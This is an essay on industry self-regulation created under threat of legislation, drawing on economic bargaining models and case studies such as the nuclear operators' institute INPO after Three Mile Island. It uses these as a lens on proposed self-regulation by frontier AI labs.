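# Industry self-regulation created under threat of legislation, from nuclear operators to film ratings

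## What self-regulation under threat is, and what it means for it to work

Industry self-regulation is when an industry's own firms, or a body they fund, write and enforce its rules. Guilds of merchants and craftsmen set and enforced quality standards for their members to protect the reputation of their goods. Modern industries have regulated themselves for the same reason and for others, such as to avoid lawsuits or to supply rules when no agency knew the business well enough to write them. Fear of legislation is another motive. In the United States, film studios, comics publishers, nuclear utilities and video-game makers all set up bodies to police themselves when the government seemed about to regulate them.

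Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now in a similar position. In 2026 they signed voluntary commitments, and according to press reports that September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body of their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Whether such a body would do any good depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what tends to happen when an industry regulates itself because it expects a law. There are about ninety years of evidence on the second question.

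### What counts as self-regulation

A brewer that decides not to advertise near schools has a company policy, which it can drop whenever it likes. If all the brewers agree not to, and pay a panel to hear complaints against any of them, they have self-regulation, and the panel can rule against a brewer that disagrees. Unlike a single company's policy, this arrangement is open to free-riding, because a brewer that quietly ignores the code still benefits from the protection the code gives the whole trade.

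Technical standards bodies are another category, though the boundary is blurred. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the International Organization for Standardization publish specifications that firms can adopt, and mostly rely on customers, contracts and governments to enforce them. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, has more than 800 standards for oil and gas. Federal and state regulators have written many of them into public rules, which makes compliance a legal requirement.

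A supervised self-regulatory organisation is closer to the state. It is a private industry body whose rules bind members by law and whose conduct a government agency oversees. The usual example is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under direct regulation, a government agency writes the rules, inspects the firms and punishes violations itself.

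Political scientists classify these arrangements a little differently. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, distinguish self-regulation, in which politicians do not intervene, from "regulated self-regulation", in which private parties make policy within a framework set by statute, and from "co-regulation", in which public and private parties make the rules together. Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, sets out a longer scale, from public regulation without private involvement to private regimes without state involvement. Most of the cases below belong just short of the private end, where Börzel places self-regulation by firms that know the state could step in. Börzel considers regimes with no government involvement rare even as a concept.

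### What counts as a threat

Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe a legislative threat as the prospect that legislators will enact something firms dislike unless the firms change their behaviour. The threat must be visible to firms, but it can be implied by a draft bill or a televised hearing rather than stated. Firms respond according to how likely they think the law is and what form they expect it to take. A separate bargaining model describes how these two factors change what firms will accept.

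The threat must be "visible", meaning that firms could see something at the time that made a law more likely than it had been. Any government could in principle regulate any industry at any time, so if that bare possibility counted, every trade code would have been written under threat and the idea would explain nothing.

Firms also fear things other than new laws:

- Prosecution uses a law that already exists. A police force or prosecutor can begin without waiting for a vote, and can begin with one company.
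- In a lawsuit a private claimant asks a court for compensation, usually for harm already done.
- A boycott needs no state at all, only customers who stay away, and it ends when its organisers are satisfied.
- An insurer can refuse cover. Where a firm cannot operate uninsured, the insurer is a gatekeeper, a party that controls access to something firms need, and its refusal can close a business faster than a legislature could.

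These threats differ in whom they affect. A statute normally binds the whole industry, careful and careless firms alike, so the threat of one gives them all a reason to act together. A lawsuit or prosecution can single out one company, and its competitors may even profit from its trouble. In practice, an industry often faces several pressures at once. Hollywood in 1934 faced both a Catholic boycott and proposals for government censorship, and it would be easy to credit the threat of a law with changes that lost ticket sales caused. The British internet providers who founded the Internet Watch Foundation in 1996 feared prosecution more than any new statute, which makes them a useful comparison.

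### The shadow of the state

Any particular threat is part of a more lasting condition, which can be called the "shadow of the state," in which private parties govern themselves because a government could step in if they fail. This condition can persist after a bill dies in committee, because the legislature can take the bill up again.

The phrase adapts the "shadow of hierarchy" of the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. Kazama (風間, 2021), in *ガバナンス・ネットワークと｢ヒエラルキーの影｣*, a Japanese survey of the concept, traces it to a 1975 study of the German federal ministries by Renate Mayntz and Scharpf. Mayntz and Scharpf noticed that departments with conflicting interests mostly settled their disputes by negotiation, although a minister had the authority to settle them by order. Each side knew that the other could appeal to their common superior, and each had a fair idea of what the superior would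 support, so they reached agreement more easily than strangers would have, and on terms close to those the superior would have imposed. Kazama likens the unused authority to a "fleet in being", a navy that stays in port and constrains the enemy simply by existing.

Kazama dates the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" to a 1993 paper, but Scharpf (1991), in *Die Handlungsfähigkeit des Staates am Ende des zwanzigsten Jahrhunderts*, already writes of negotiations "im Schatten der Hierarchie", and by then the parties include business and other organised interests as well as civil servants. In this account, the state could decide alone if it had to, but it prefers agreement because it is politically cautious or lacks the information to decide well. The possibility of an imposed decision still affects the talks, even when all the parties would consider that decision a poor one. It makes stubborn haggling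 less effective and gives constructive proposals more weight.

The threat of legislation can help an industry keep an agreement as well as reach one. Börzel points out that business associations seldom have sanctions strong enough to stop their own members from cheating. If cheating might lead the state to step in, members have a reason to comply that the association could not provide itself. This holds only while the threat is credible, which in Börzel's account requires a government with the resources to make and enforce a law, an administration able to coordinate those resources, and enough independence to act against resistance. Firms are therefore more willing to cooperate with a more capable government, but that government needs their cooperation less, while a government that depends on firms because it cannot do the job itself has little to threaten them with.

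Scholars disagree about how much the shadow explains. Kazama reports an objection by Annette Töller, who studied voluntary regulation in the pharmaceutical industry and regards the shadow as little more than a metaphor. Töller argues that it presupposes a state that can intervene whenever it likes, when governments often turn to self-regulation because they cannot intervene. On this view, companies respond to pressure from consumers, campaigners and the press. Kazama also questions whether the idea can be carried over from ministries to markets. Ministry officials talk constantly with their superiors, so they know what the minister wants and the minister has some idea of what they are doing. Legislatures and industries lack such close contact, and once a private scheme is running, governments tend to stop following it and lose the knowledge they would need to check on it.

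Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, take a middle position, arguing that other pressures can replace the shadow where states are too weak to threaten anyone. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a short research project that its author calls unpolished, covers six efforts by scientists or companies to limit a dangerous technology. Avoiding outside regulation was a large motive for the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on limits for recombinant DNA research. It seems to have played no part in 1939 and 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold nuclear results that might help Germany. The Szilard case proves little about industry, because his colleagues were scientists afraid of a German bomb, not companies with competitors and shareholders. But it does rule out the strongest version of the claim,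 that nobody restrains themselves without a threat of government regulation.

### Four meanings of "it works"

People who say whether self-regulation works may be judging any of four things. The first is whether the body survives, with members, money and staff some years later. The second is whether members comply with the code, which takes audits or complaint records to establish. The third is whether the harm that caused the alarm, such as accidents or under-age drinking, has fallen. The fourth is whether the industry has averted the law, which was many firms' reason for regulating themselves.

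Self-regulation can head off a bill and achieve high compliance while barely reducing the harm, as an invented example shows. Twelve companies make batteries for electric bicycles, and the batteries cause 400 house fires a year. A legislature drafts a bill to require an automatic cut-off in every battery, which engineers expect to cut the fires to 150 a year. The companies set up a Battery Safety Council and adopt a code that requires a warning label and a charging test, and the legislature drops the bill. Five years later the Council has thirty employees, and its auditors find eleven of the twelve companies in full compliance. There are still 380 fires a year, because most start with cheap replacement chargers, which neither the label nor the test addresses.

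The Council has survived, its members comply, there is no law, and there are twenty fewer fires a year than in the year before the code. But the bill would have prevented another 230 fires a year. A legislator deciding whether to drop the bill should compare the code's results with what the bill would have achieved, rather than with the year before the code. That comparison is much harder to make because nobody can count the fires under a law that never took effect.

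Now suppose that the code had required the cut-off from the start. Fires drop to 150, and the legislature writes the code into law so that importers have to follow it too. The Council has nothing left to do and closes. It has failed the tests of survival and of averting a law, even though far fewer houses burn. Loke found a similar pattern in real cases, where governments usually step in after an early private effort and codify its rules, as when the US National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar recommendations into conditions of funding.

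The four outcomes also appear at different times. It is often clear within a year or two whether a law has been prevented, but a change in the harm may take a decade to show, and firms' incentives can shift in the meantime. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, by Héritier and Sandra Eckert, examines voluntary environmental agreements in the European paper and plastics industries. The threat of legislation made the firms willing to regulate themselves. Once they had pre-empted the legislation, they carried out their agreements under only weak government control, and the two industries performed differently because their market incentives differed. A threat can therefore be enough to produce a code but have much less influence on what the code achieves.

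Harm is the measure that matters most to the public, but in some industries it is the hardest to assess. Reactor accidents and house fires can be counted, but people disputed even at the time whether gangster films and horror comics damaged children. If the alarm was exaggerated, a code that removed the offending material may have prevented no harm while doing considerable harm to writers, artists and readers. Averting a law may also be a good result, since the law might have been worse than the code.

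### The cases

The years below show when each body, or the code an industry had instead of one, was created. Several industries had written weaker codes earlier.

| Industry | Year | Trigger | Threat | Body created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film content (US) | 1934 | Catholic campaign against indecent films | Government censorship, alongside a boycott | Production Code Administration |
| Spirits advertising (US) | 1934 | End of Prohibition | New legal limits on drink and its advertising | Code run by the distillers' trade association |
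| Comics (US) | 1954 | Senate hearings on comics and juvenile delinquency | State and local bans, possible federal action | Comics Code Authority |
| Cigarette advertising (US) | 1964 | Surgeon General's report on smoking | Federal rules on warnings and advertising | Cigarette Advertising Code, with its own administrator |
| Film ratings (US) | 1968 | Supreme Court rulings on material for minors | State and local classification laws | Code and Rating Administration |
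| Nuclear power (US) | 1979 | Accident at Three Mile Island | Much stricter federal regulation | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) |
| Video games (US) | 1994 | Senate hearings on violent games | Bill for a federal ratings commission | Entertainment Software Rating Board |
| Internet providers (UK) | 1996 | Police warning about child abuse images in newsgroups | Prosecution under existing law | Internet Watch Foundation |
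| Frontier AI | 2023 | Rapid spread of AI chatbots | Proposed AI laws in several jurisdictions | Frontier Model Forum |

The table includes only cases in which a threatened industry produced a self-regulatory body or code. It leaves out industries that did nothing and those that offered to regulate themselves too late to stop a law. It therefore shows what followed when a threat of legislation led to self-regulation, but cannot show how often that happens.

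## How a threat of legislation changes what firms will accept

An industry that opposes a bill can fight it, wait to see whether it passes, or offer to do part of what the bill would require. Economists began to model this choice in the 1990s, mostly for pollution, because governments were then accepting promises from polluters in place of rules. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, mention hundreds of such agreements since the early 1990s, many of them in Europe. German energy companies promised to cut carbon dioxide under threat of a carbon tax, and Norwegian firms made agreements on waste under threat of a packaging tax. The same reasoning applies to any burden firms want to avoid, such as a ratings board or a safety inspection.

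### The most an industry will pay

In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997; journal version, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, 1998), Segerson and Miceli model a negotiation between one firm and one regulator. If the two fail to agree, a law passes with some probability. The firm therefore compares the certain cost of an agreement with the cost of a law that may never pass. Segerson and Miceli showed that with a single firm, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to taking their chances in the legislature. In general, the more likely the law is to pass, the more the firm will agree to do.

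Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, write the firm's side of the bargain as an inequality. For a firm that has done nothing so far, it reduces to

C(q) ≤ p × C(q*)

Here q is the cut in pollution under the agreement, q* is the cut the law would require, C is the cost of making a cut, and p is the probability that the law passes.

In an agreement of this kind, the regulator promises to hold off in return. When an industry writes its own code, nobody has promised it anything, and the law may still come. The code only makes the law less likely. Call the cost of the law L, its probability without the code p₀ and its probability with the code p₁. Firms will accept a code that costs K only if K plus p₁ × L is no more than p₀ × L, which means

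K ≤ (p₀ − p₁) × L

The most they will pay is the fall in the probability of the law times the cost of the law.

Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 million and has a 40% chance of passing. Without a code, the industry expects to lose 40 million. A code that cuts the chance to 10% reduces that expected loss to 10 million, so the industry will pay up to 30 million for it. This assumes that money spent on the code is wasted if the law passes anyway. If work done under the code counts towards complying with the law, as in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the industry will pay up to about 33 million.

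The most that firms will pay for a code depends on how much it reduces the chance of a law, so they may offer little whether a law is very likely or unlikely. If a law would cost them 100 million and a code would cut its chance from 95% to 90%, they will pay at most 5 million. If the chance is 10% with or without a code, they will pay nothing. An industry has most reason to make an offer when a law is likely but still avoidable.

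Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain where the threat of legislation comes from. In their model, firms first decide how much to do voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to campaign for a law, which means informing themselves, organising and lobbying. If they campaign, the firms lobby back, and the government sets a requirement that reflects the pressure from both sides. The firms then produce and sell their goods. Firms can prevent the campaign by doing just enough voluntarily that consumers don't find campaigning worth the effort.

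Suppose a campaign would cost consumers 20 million and win them a law worth 50 million to them, leaving a net gain of 30 million. If firms voluntarily provide measures worth slightly more than 30 million, consumers are better off not campaigning. If a campaign would cost 60 million, nobody will start one, and firms need do nothing. If it would cost only 2 million, firms would have to offer nearly everything in the law, and they may prefer to fight it. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that cheaper campaigning always helps the public. If campaigning becomes too cheap, firms may stop trying to pre-empt the law, and both sides then pay for a political fight.

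### Why each firm would rather leave it to the others

So far we have treated the ten firms as a single actor, but in practice each decides for itself whether to keep to the code. Brau and Carraro (2011) point out in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* that the benefits of an agreement often spill over to firms that never signed it.

At the ceiling of 30 million, each firm pays 3 million. Suppose that each firm that drops out raises the chance of the law by 3 percentage points, so that the chance returns to 40% if all ten leave. The first firm to leave saves 3 million. Its share of the cost of the law is 10 million, so the extra risk costs it 0.3 million, leaving it 2.7 million better off. The other nine firms also lose 0.3 million each, but the defector does not bear those losses. Every firm has the same incentive to leave.

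Firms would still have a reason to leave a cheaper code. If the code cost each firm 2 million, each would expect to pay 3 million in all (2 million for the code and 1 million for the remaining risk of the law), compared with 4 million without a code. All ten would gain, yet each would still save 2 million by leaving and lose only 0.3 million. A firm will keep to the code voluntarily only if it costs that firm 0.3 million or less. This limit comes to 3 million for the whole industry, a tenth of what the firms would be willing to pay if they could bind one another. With twenty equal firms, it would be a twentieth.

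Maxwell and colleagues find the same gap in their model. Firms that choose their measures together can prevent a campaign in situations where firms acting separately cannot. Separate action can still succeed if a small effort is enough and each firm knows that the campaign will begin if it does less. They conclude that antitrust law should let competitors coordinate on reducing pollution. They also cite a 1995 study by Arora and Cason in which voluntary cuts were more likely in industries that a few large firms did not dominate, even though free-riding might be expected to defeat voluntary action among many firms. Maxwell and colleagues' explanation is that the number of firms also affects how much voluntary action it takes to prevent a law.

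Lawmakers can make leaving the code unprofitable by announcing that they will pass the law if any firm defects. If firms believe this, a defector raises the chance of the law from 10% to 100%, and its expected loss from the law rises from 1 million to 10 million. Leaving would save it the 3 million cost of the code but add 9 million in expected losses, so it stays. Firms do not need to believe the announcement completely, because leaving stops being worthwhile once it would push the chance of the law above 40%.

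Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, study a related rule for pollution from scattered sources such as farmland. Farmers first try to meet a goal voluntarily, and if they miss it, they face a tax based on the overall level of pollution. This makes the farmers collectively responsible for the result, which is useful when a regulator cannot tell how much pollution each farm caused.

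A trigger of this kind has two weaknesses. First, it deters firms from leaving only if they believe lawmakers would punish nine firms that kept their word because a tenth did not. Second, it gives leverage to whichever firm objects least to the law, since the others need its signature. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found a "toughest firm principle" in negotiations between a regulator and several firms, meaning that the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

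In the example, a firm would stay in the code if leaving meant losing more than 2.7 million. Lawmakers could impose that penalty, but so could a gatekeeper, by refusing to deal with firms outside the code.

### When some firms pay for everyone

Lawmakers may not care how many firms take part as long as the industry as a whole meets a target. Dawson and Segerson found that in that case, self-regulation can succeed even if some firms free-ride.

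Their simplest example has two identical firms that each earn $100 and emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16 and threatens a tax of $4 per unit if they do not. The cost of cutting emissions, in dollars, is the square of the number of units a firm cuts, so 2 units cost $4 and 4 units cost $16. Under the tax, each firm would spend $4 to cut 2 units and pay $32 in tax on the other 8, leaving it with $64. The table gives the profits of the two firms, A and B, for each combination of choices.

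| | B takes part | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes part** | A 96, B 96 | A 84, B 100 |
| **A stays out** | A 100, B 84 | A 64, B 64 |

If A takes part, B earns $100 by staying out, compared with $96 by joining. If A stays out, B earns $84 by taking part, compared with $64 under the tax. In the stable outcome, one firm therefore makes all the cuts and the other makes none, though the example doesn't determine which. The industry meets the target and nobody pays the tax, but the cuts cost $16 in total, when two equal cuts would have cost $8. If the regulator demands a fall to 12 units instead, a firm acting alone would earn only $36, exactly what it would keep under the tax, so it is also possible that neither firm acts.

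With more firms, the group that forms is the smallest one whose members still prefer the agreement to the tax. In the earlier example of ten firms, suppose lawmakers will certainly pass the law unless the industry spends 30 million on a code, no matter who pays. If it does, the chance of the law falls to 10%. Avoiding certain passage is worth 9 million to each firm. Three firms would not fund the code, because it would cost them 10 million each. Four would, at 7.5 million each, and the other six would pay nothing. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then give up and the law would pass. A group of five would be less stable, because any one of them could leave and count on the other four to continue.

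In a 1997 survey that Dawson and Segerson quote, the European Environment Agency similarly observed that small and medium-sized firms tended to free-ride in agreements that ran through trade associations. The agency thought this might do little harm to the environmental results but could make the agreements unstable.

In Dawson and Segerson's model, the industry always earns more under the voluntary approach than under the tax, but the same cut in pollution costs society more. This result favors the tax, but Dawson and Segerson don't conclude that regulators should simply impose it, because their model leaves out political resistance to taxes and the difficulty of taxing every source of pollution.

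### What makes a threat credible

*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who argue that voluntary schemes tend to work best when firms have good reason to expect regulation if they fail. Visible facts can change how likely firms think a law is or how much they expect it to cost them.

A drafted bill affects both the probability of a law and its expected cost. It saves the months that drafting takes, so the legislature could act sooner, and it lets firms estimate what they would have to spend. The probability also depends on whether a majority supports the bill and whether an election might remove that majority. The cost also depends on the competence of the agency that would enforce the law. If the agency could make only half of the ten firms comply, the law would cost the industry 50 million instead of 100 million, and the most the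 industry would pay for the code would fall from 30 million to 15 million. This is one reason Börzel counts the resources to enforce a law among the conditions for a credible threat.

A deadline matters because firms gain from delay. Suppose the 100 million is 10 million a year over the next ten years. An industry that spends two years discussing a code saves 20 million, even if the talks fail and the law then passes. Lawmakers can limit this saving by setting a date on which the bill goes to a vote unless an adequate code is in force.

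Delay is also the main danger of an agreement that nobody can enforce, because firms can sign it and do nothing until someone notices. Most models, including Segerson and Miceli's, assume that firms do what they have agreed to do. A 2007 paper by Matthieu Glachant on non-binding agreements drops this assumption. Fleckinger and Glachant explain that when enforcement is imperfect, an agreement no longer always emerges. By the reasoning above, firms will keep to a non-binding agreement only if the law remains possible after they sign and someone checks on them soon enough that cheating saves them little. A legislature that permanently drops its bill when firms sign therefore gives up its means of making them comply.

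Firms can also spend money to weaken the threat. Glachant's *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (2003) treats the probability of the law as the outcome of a lobbying contest rather than as fixed. In the ten-firm example, if spending 10 million on lobbying would cut the chance of the law from 40% to 10%, as the code would, no firm would support a code that costs 30 million. Fear of a law therefore leads to a code only where a code is cheaper than lobbying as a way to stop the law, or where the two work better together.

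The model also depends on codes reducing the demand for laws, and there is experimental evidence that they do. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, a paper in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Firms therefore have a reason to want full participation, and a single prominent defector may do more damage than the 3 percentage points in the example.

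### Whether the public gains

A code can leave the public better off than a bill would, because the bill might not pass. In the example of the ten firms, if the law would bring the public benefits worth 200 million at a cost of 100 million, its net gain would be 100 million. A 40% chance of passing makes the bill worth 40 million in expectation. The code costs 30 million and leaves a 10% chance of the law, which is worth 10 million, so the code has to bring benefits of 60 million to match the bill. If it requires the cheapest and most effective measures, and these bring 90 million, the public gains. If it consists of labels that bring 20 million, the public would have been better off with no code and a 40% chance of the law.

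One general reason to hope for the better result is that the first cuts in pollution are usually the cheapest. Suppose that a cut of 10 units costs firms 100 million, that costs rise with the square of the cut, and that a law requiring all 10 has a 40% chance of passing. On average, the law would deliver 4 units and cost firms 40 million. Firms would therefore accept a guaranteed cut of up to about 6.3 units, which also costs 40 million. The regulator might settle for somewhat less than 4 units to avoid the risk of getting nothing and the effort of promoting a bill. The agreed cut would fall between those limits, depending on who bargains better.

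In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm can strengthen its bargaining position by making a modest cut in pollution before negotiations begin. The regulator must put effort into getting a bill passed, for example by producing evidence that the pollution needs regulating, and it makes more effort when the law would add more to what the firm already does. An early cut leaves the law with less to add, so the regulator makes less effort and the law becomes less likely. If legislation is the regulator's only option, the public still gains, because the early cut remains in place when the bill fails. But if the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement, the firm gets easier terms because the threat of legislation is weaker, and the public ends up worse off than if the firm had done nothing in advance.

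Maxwell and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, consumers can still campaign for a law after firms have acted, and a campaign would then produce more total pollution control than it would have without the voluntary measures. If consumers still choose not to campaign, they must be at least as well off as they would have been with the law. This result assumes that consumers know what a campaign could win them, and that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. The law in this comparison is the one lobbying would have produced, which in their model is weaker than the best law for society, and the voluntary measures may be weaker still.

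The experiments with voters, activists and officials fit both views. People who drop their demand for a law once a modest programme exists may have judged correctly that what a law would add is not worth fighting for, or they may have overestimated what the programme does.

### A test with toxic emissions

Maxwell and colleagues tested their main prediction, that a greater threat of regulation leads firms to do more voluntarily, using data on toxic chemical releases in the United States. A federal law required manufacturers above a certain size to report their releases of more than 400 chemicals from 1987, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first published the figures in June 1989. The 1998 draft covers seventeen of these chemicals, which it describes as unregulated at the time. Total releases of the seventeen fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992.

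The draft compares states year by year over that period, measuring each state's releases per dollar of goods shipped by seven industries that together caused most of the pollution. Nobody can observe the threat of regulation directly, so Maxwell and colleagues used membership per head of population in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a proxy. Members of such groups care about pollution and are already organised, which makes it easier to start a campaign for stricter state rules or enforcement.

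A simple comparison could mislead, because membership and pollution may each affect the other. People who care about the environment may, for instance, choose to live in cleaner states. Maxwell and colleagues therefore used two-stage least squares. They first predicted each state's membership from its toxic releases and from characteristics such as population, level of education and Republican vote in 1988. They then found that states with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of shipments. The relationship was highly statistically significant after allowing for income, population, land and water area, and a general trend towards cleaner production. Their published article of 2000 reports the same relationship.

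In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut releases of seventeen chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988, with no penalty for refusing. From 1991 to 1994 releases of these chemicals fell by 42%, while releases of the other reported chemicals fell by 22%. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that companies may have taken the request as a sign that regulation was coming. Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* summarises research that separates the effect of voluntary commitments from that of the threat of regulation. The research found that the commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat reduced them significantly.

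The state comparison is weakest in its use of Sierra Club membership as a stand-in for the threat of legislation. A state with many members probably also has more customers who avoid polluters, more residents willing to sue and more local newspapers interested in the subject. Any of these could have led firms to cut their emissions even if no new law was likely. The draft also cites two studies of how investors reacted. Hamilton found that firms reporting releases lost $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures first came out. Konar and Cohen found that the firms with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Shareholders may have feared regulation, but they may equally have feared lawsuits or bad publicity. The state figures also combine firms inside and outside the chemical industry's own code, so they cannot show whether its members complied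 with it.

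## Firms that suffer for each other's failures: the nuclear operators' institute

In the ten-firm example, a firm that left the code saved money while the other nine bore most of the added risk. American electric utilities learned in 1979 that owning nuclear plants put them in much the same position, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to deal with it.

The institute was founded after an accident on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and one of the reactors began to lose its cooling water. The operators misread the problem and switched off the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, put the release of radioactive iodine-131 at less than 20 curies, out of 66 million in the reactor. Their book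 is an official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

President Carter appointed an inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, concluded that the equipment had been good enough to keep the accident minor, but that the operators' training had not prepared them for it. Operators in an earlier incident had made the same mistake with the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's supplier then urged that operators get clear instructions, but nobody had sent any by the time of the Three Mile Island accident 13 months later.

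Utilities at that time took little interest in one another's reactors. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees's book about INPO, quotes officials who remembered each company as an "island unto itself".

### What the Kemeny Commission asked for and what the utilities feared

The Kemeny Commission doubted that more rules alone would help. It thought the existing rules were so voluminous that people in the industry had come to equate compliance with safety. It wanted a restructured agency to set strict standards, penalise utilities that failed to report safety problems, make unannounced inspections, and define in advance which violations would close a plant. It also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", with independent evaluations and a system for sharing operating experience from every plant.

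It suggested INPO for this second job. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry, dates INPO's creation to December 1979. But the Kemeny report, dated 30 October, already calls INPO "recently created", so the utilities had begun setting it up before the inquiry made its recommendations.

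They had reason to hurry. On 31 October, House and Senate subcommittees held a joint hearing, printed as U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980). Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House subcommittee, had opposed a moratorium on permits for new plants but now leaned towards one until the industry and its regulators "both get their houses in order". The Senate had already voted for a limited ban on construction. The NRC had stopped granting operating licences and did not issue another for full power until August 1980. Utilities had 92 reactors under construction, and a long halt would have left them paying for plants they could not run.

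Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, gives a different explanation. He points out that no statute or executive order created INPO, and attributes its creation to the Price-Anderson Act, which limits reactor owners' liability and makes them all contribute to compensation after a large accident. In his account, Three Mile Island made the utilities realise that they were insuring the worst operator among them. The two explanations are compatible, since a moratorium would also have harmed careful utilities because of a careless one's failure.

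### From the plant visit to the insurance premium

The GAO, Congress's auditor, noted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, recalls an ultimatum at the start that made membership mandatory in practice. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), he gives much of the credit to one industry leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power.

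The National Commission described how the system worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. About every two years, a team of some 20 people evaluated each site. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were staff from other companies who joined only for that visit. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how the plant dealt with its mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it wanted managers to look for problems rather than just complete a list.

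INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of plants got a 1 and another 40% to 50% got a 2. At the industry conference INPO held each November, its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1. Executives with better plants might offer to lend staff to a struggling one.

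The grades also affected what a utility paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the utilities, covers damage to their plants and some of the cost of replacing lost power. Its staff could see the grades and charged less for well-graded plants. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover. The insurer therefore supplied the penalty for defection that was missing in the ten-firm example, and no utility ever left.

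INPO also evaluated and accredited the utilities' training programmes every two years. The Kemeny Commission had instead proposed that a government agency accredit the schools that trained operators.

If all this failed, INPO could tell the NRC. The two bodies met four times a year, and INPO notified the agency of serious problems at particular plants. From 1990 the NRC required its resident inspectors, who work at the plants full time, to read every INPO evaluation of their site. They could not keep copies of the evaluations or base regulatory action on them, but they had to check that the utility itself had reported any significant safety problem.

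### Peach Bottom

The National Commission treats Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, as the case in which INPO proved its power. The case has a dated record because Austin, president of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, sent the NRC a copy of a confidential letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate (Austin, 1988).

INPO's evaluators reported declining performance to the company's chief executive in December 1984. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the station were "unacceptably low", and wrote again because the company's managers had been so defensive. In April 1986 a small team checked on progress, and Pate met the top two executives privately after an operating error with the control rods. INPO evaluated the plant again in October and raised its grade to 4. The NRC had also been pressing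 the company, and its chairman met the chief executive in November.

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the company to shut down the reactor that was still running. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff had periodically slept or been inattentive on shift for at least five months, and managers either knew or should have known. Witnesses in the company's investigation described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

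The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting this order, but Pate, in his letter, and the NRC both attribute it to the reports of sleeping operators. The National Commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for about 15 months after its first 5. For more than two years, grades, letters and private meetings had failed to change the company. The plant closed only when the NRC, which had the legal power to close it, learned that operators were reported to be sleeping.

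INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. At the company's request, INPO formed a panel of five industry advisers, but in August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting them. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because the approach at headquarters had not changed. INPO was asking for more than Pate expected the regulator to demand. In September the NRC's commissioners also rejected the company's claim that the trouble was mainly at the plant, and INPO rated Peach Bottom 5 again.

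Pate's letter to the board committee followed in January 1988. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to TMIA (2019), a campaign group. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* that the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million for the company and fined 33 present or former operators, the first individual operators it had penalised. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989. The shutdown gave the board a reason to listen to INPO, which told it that the company's own executives were at fault.

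### The record since 1979

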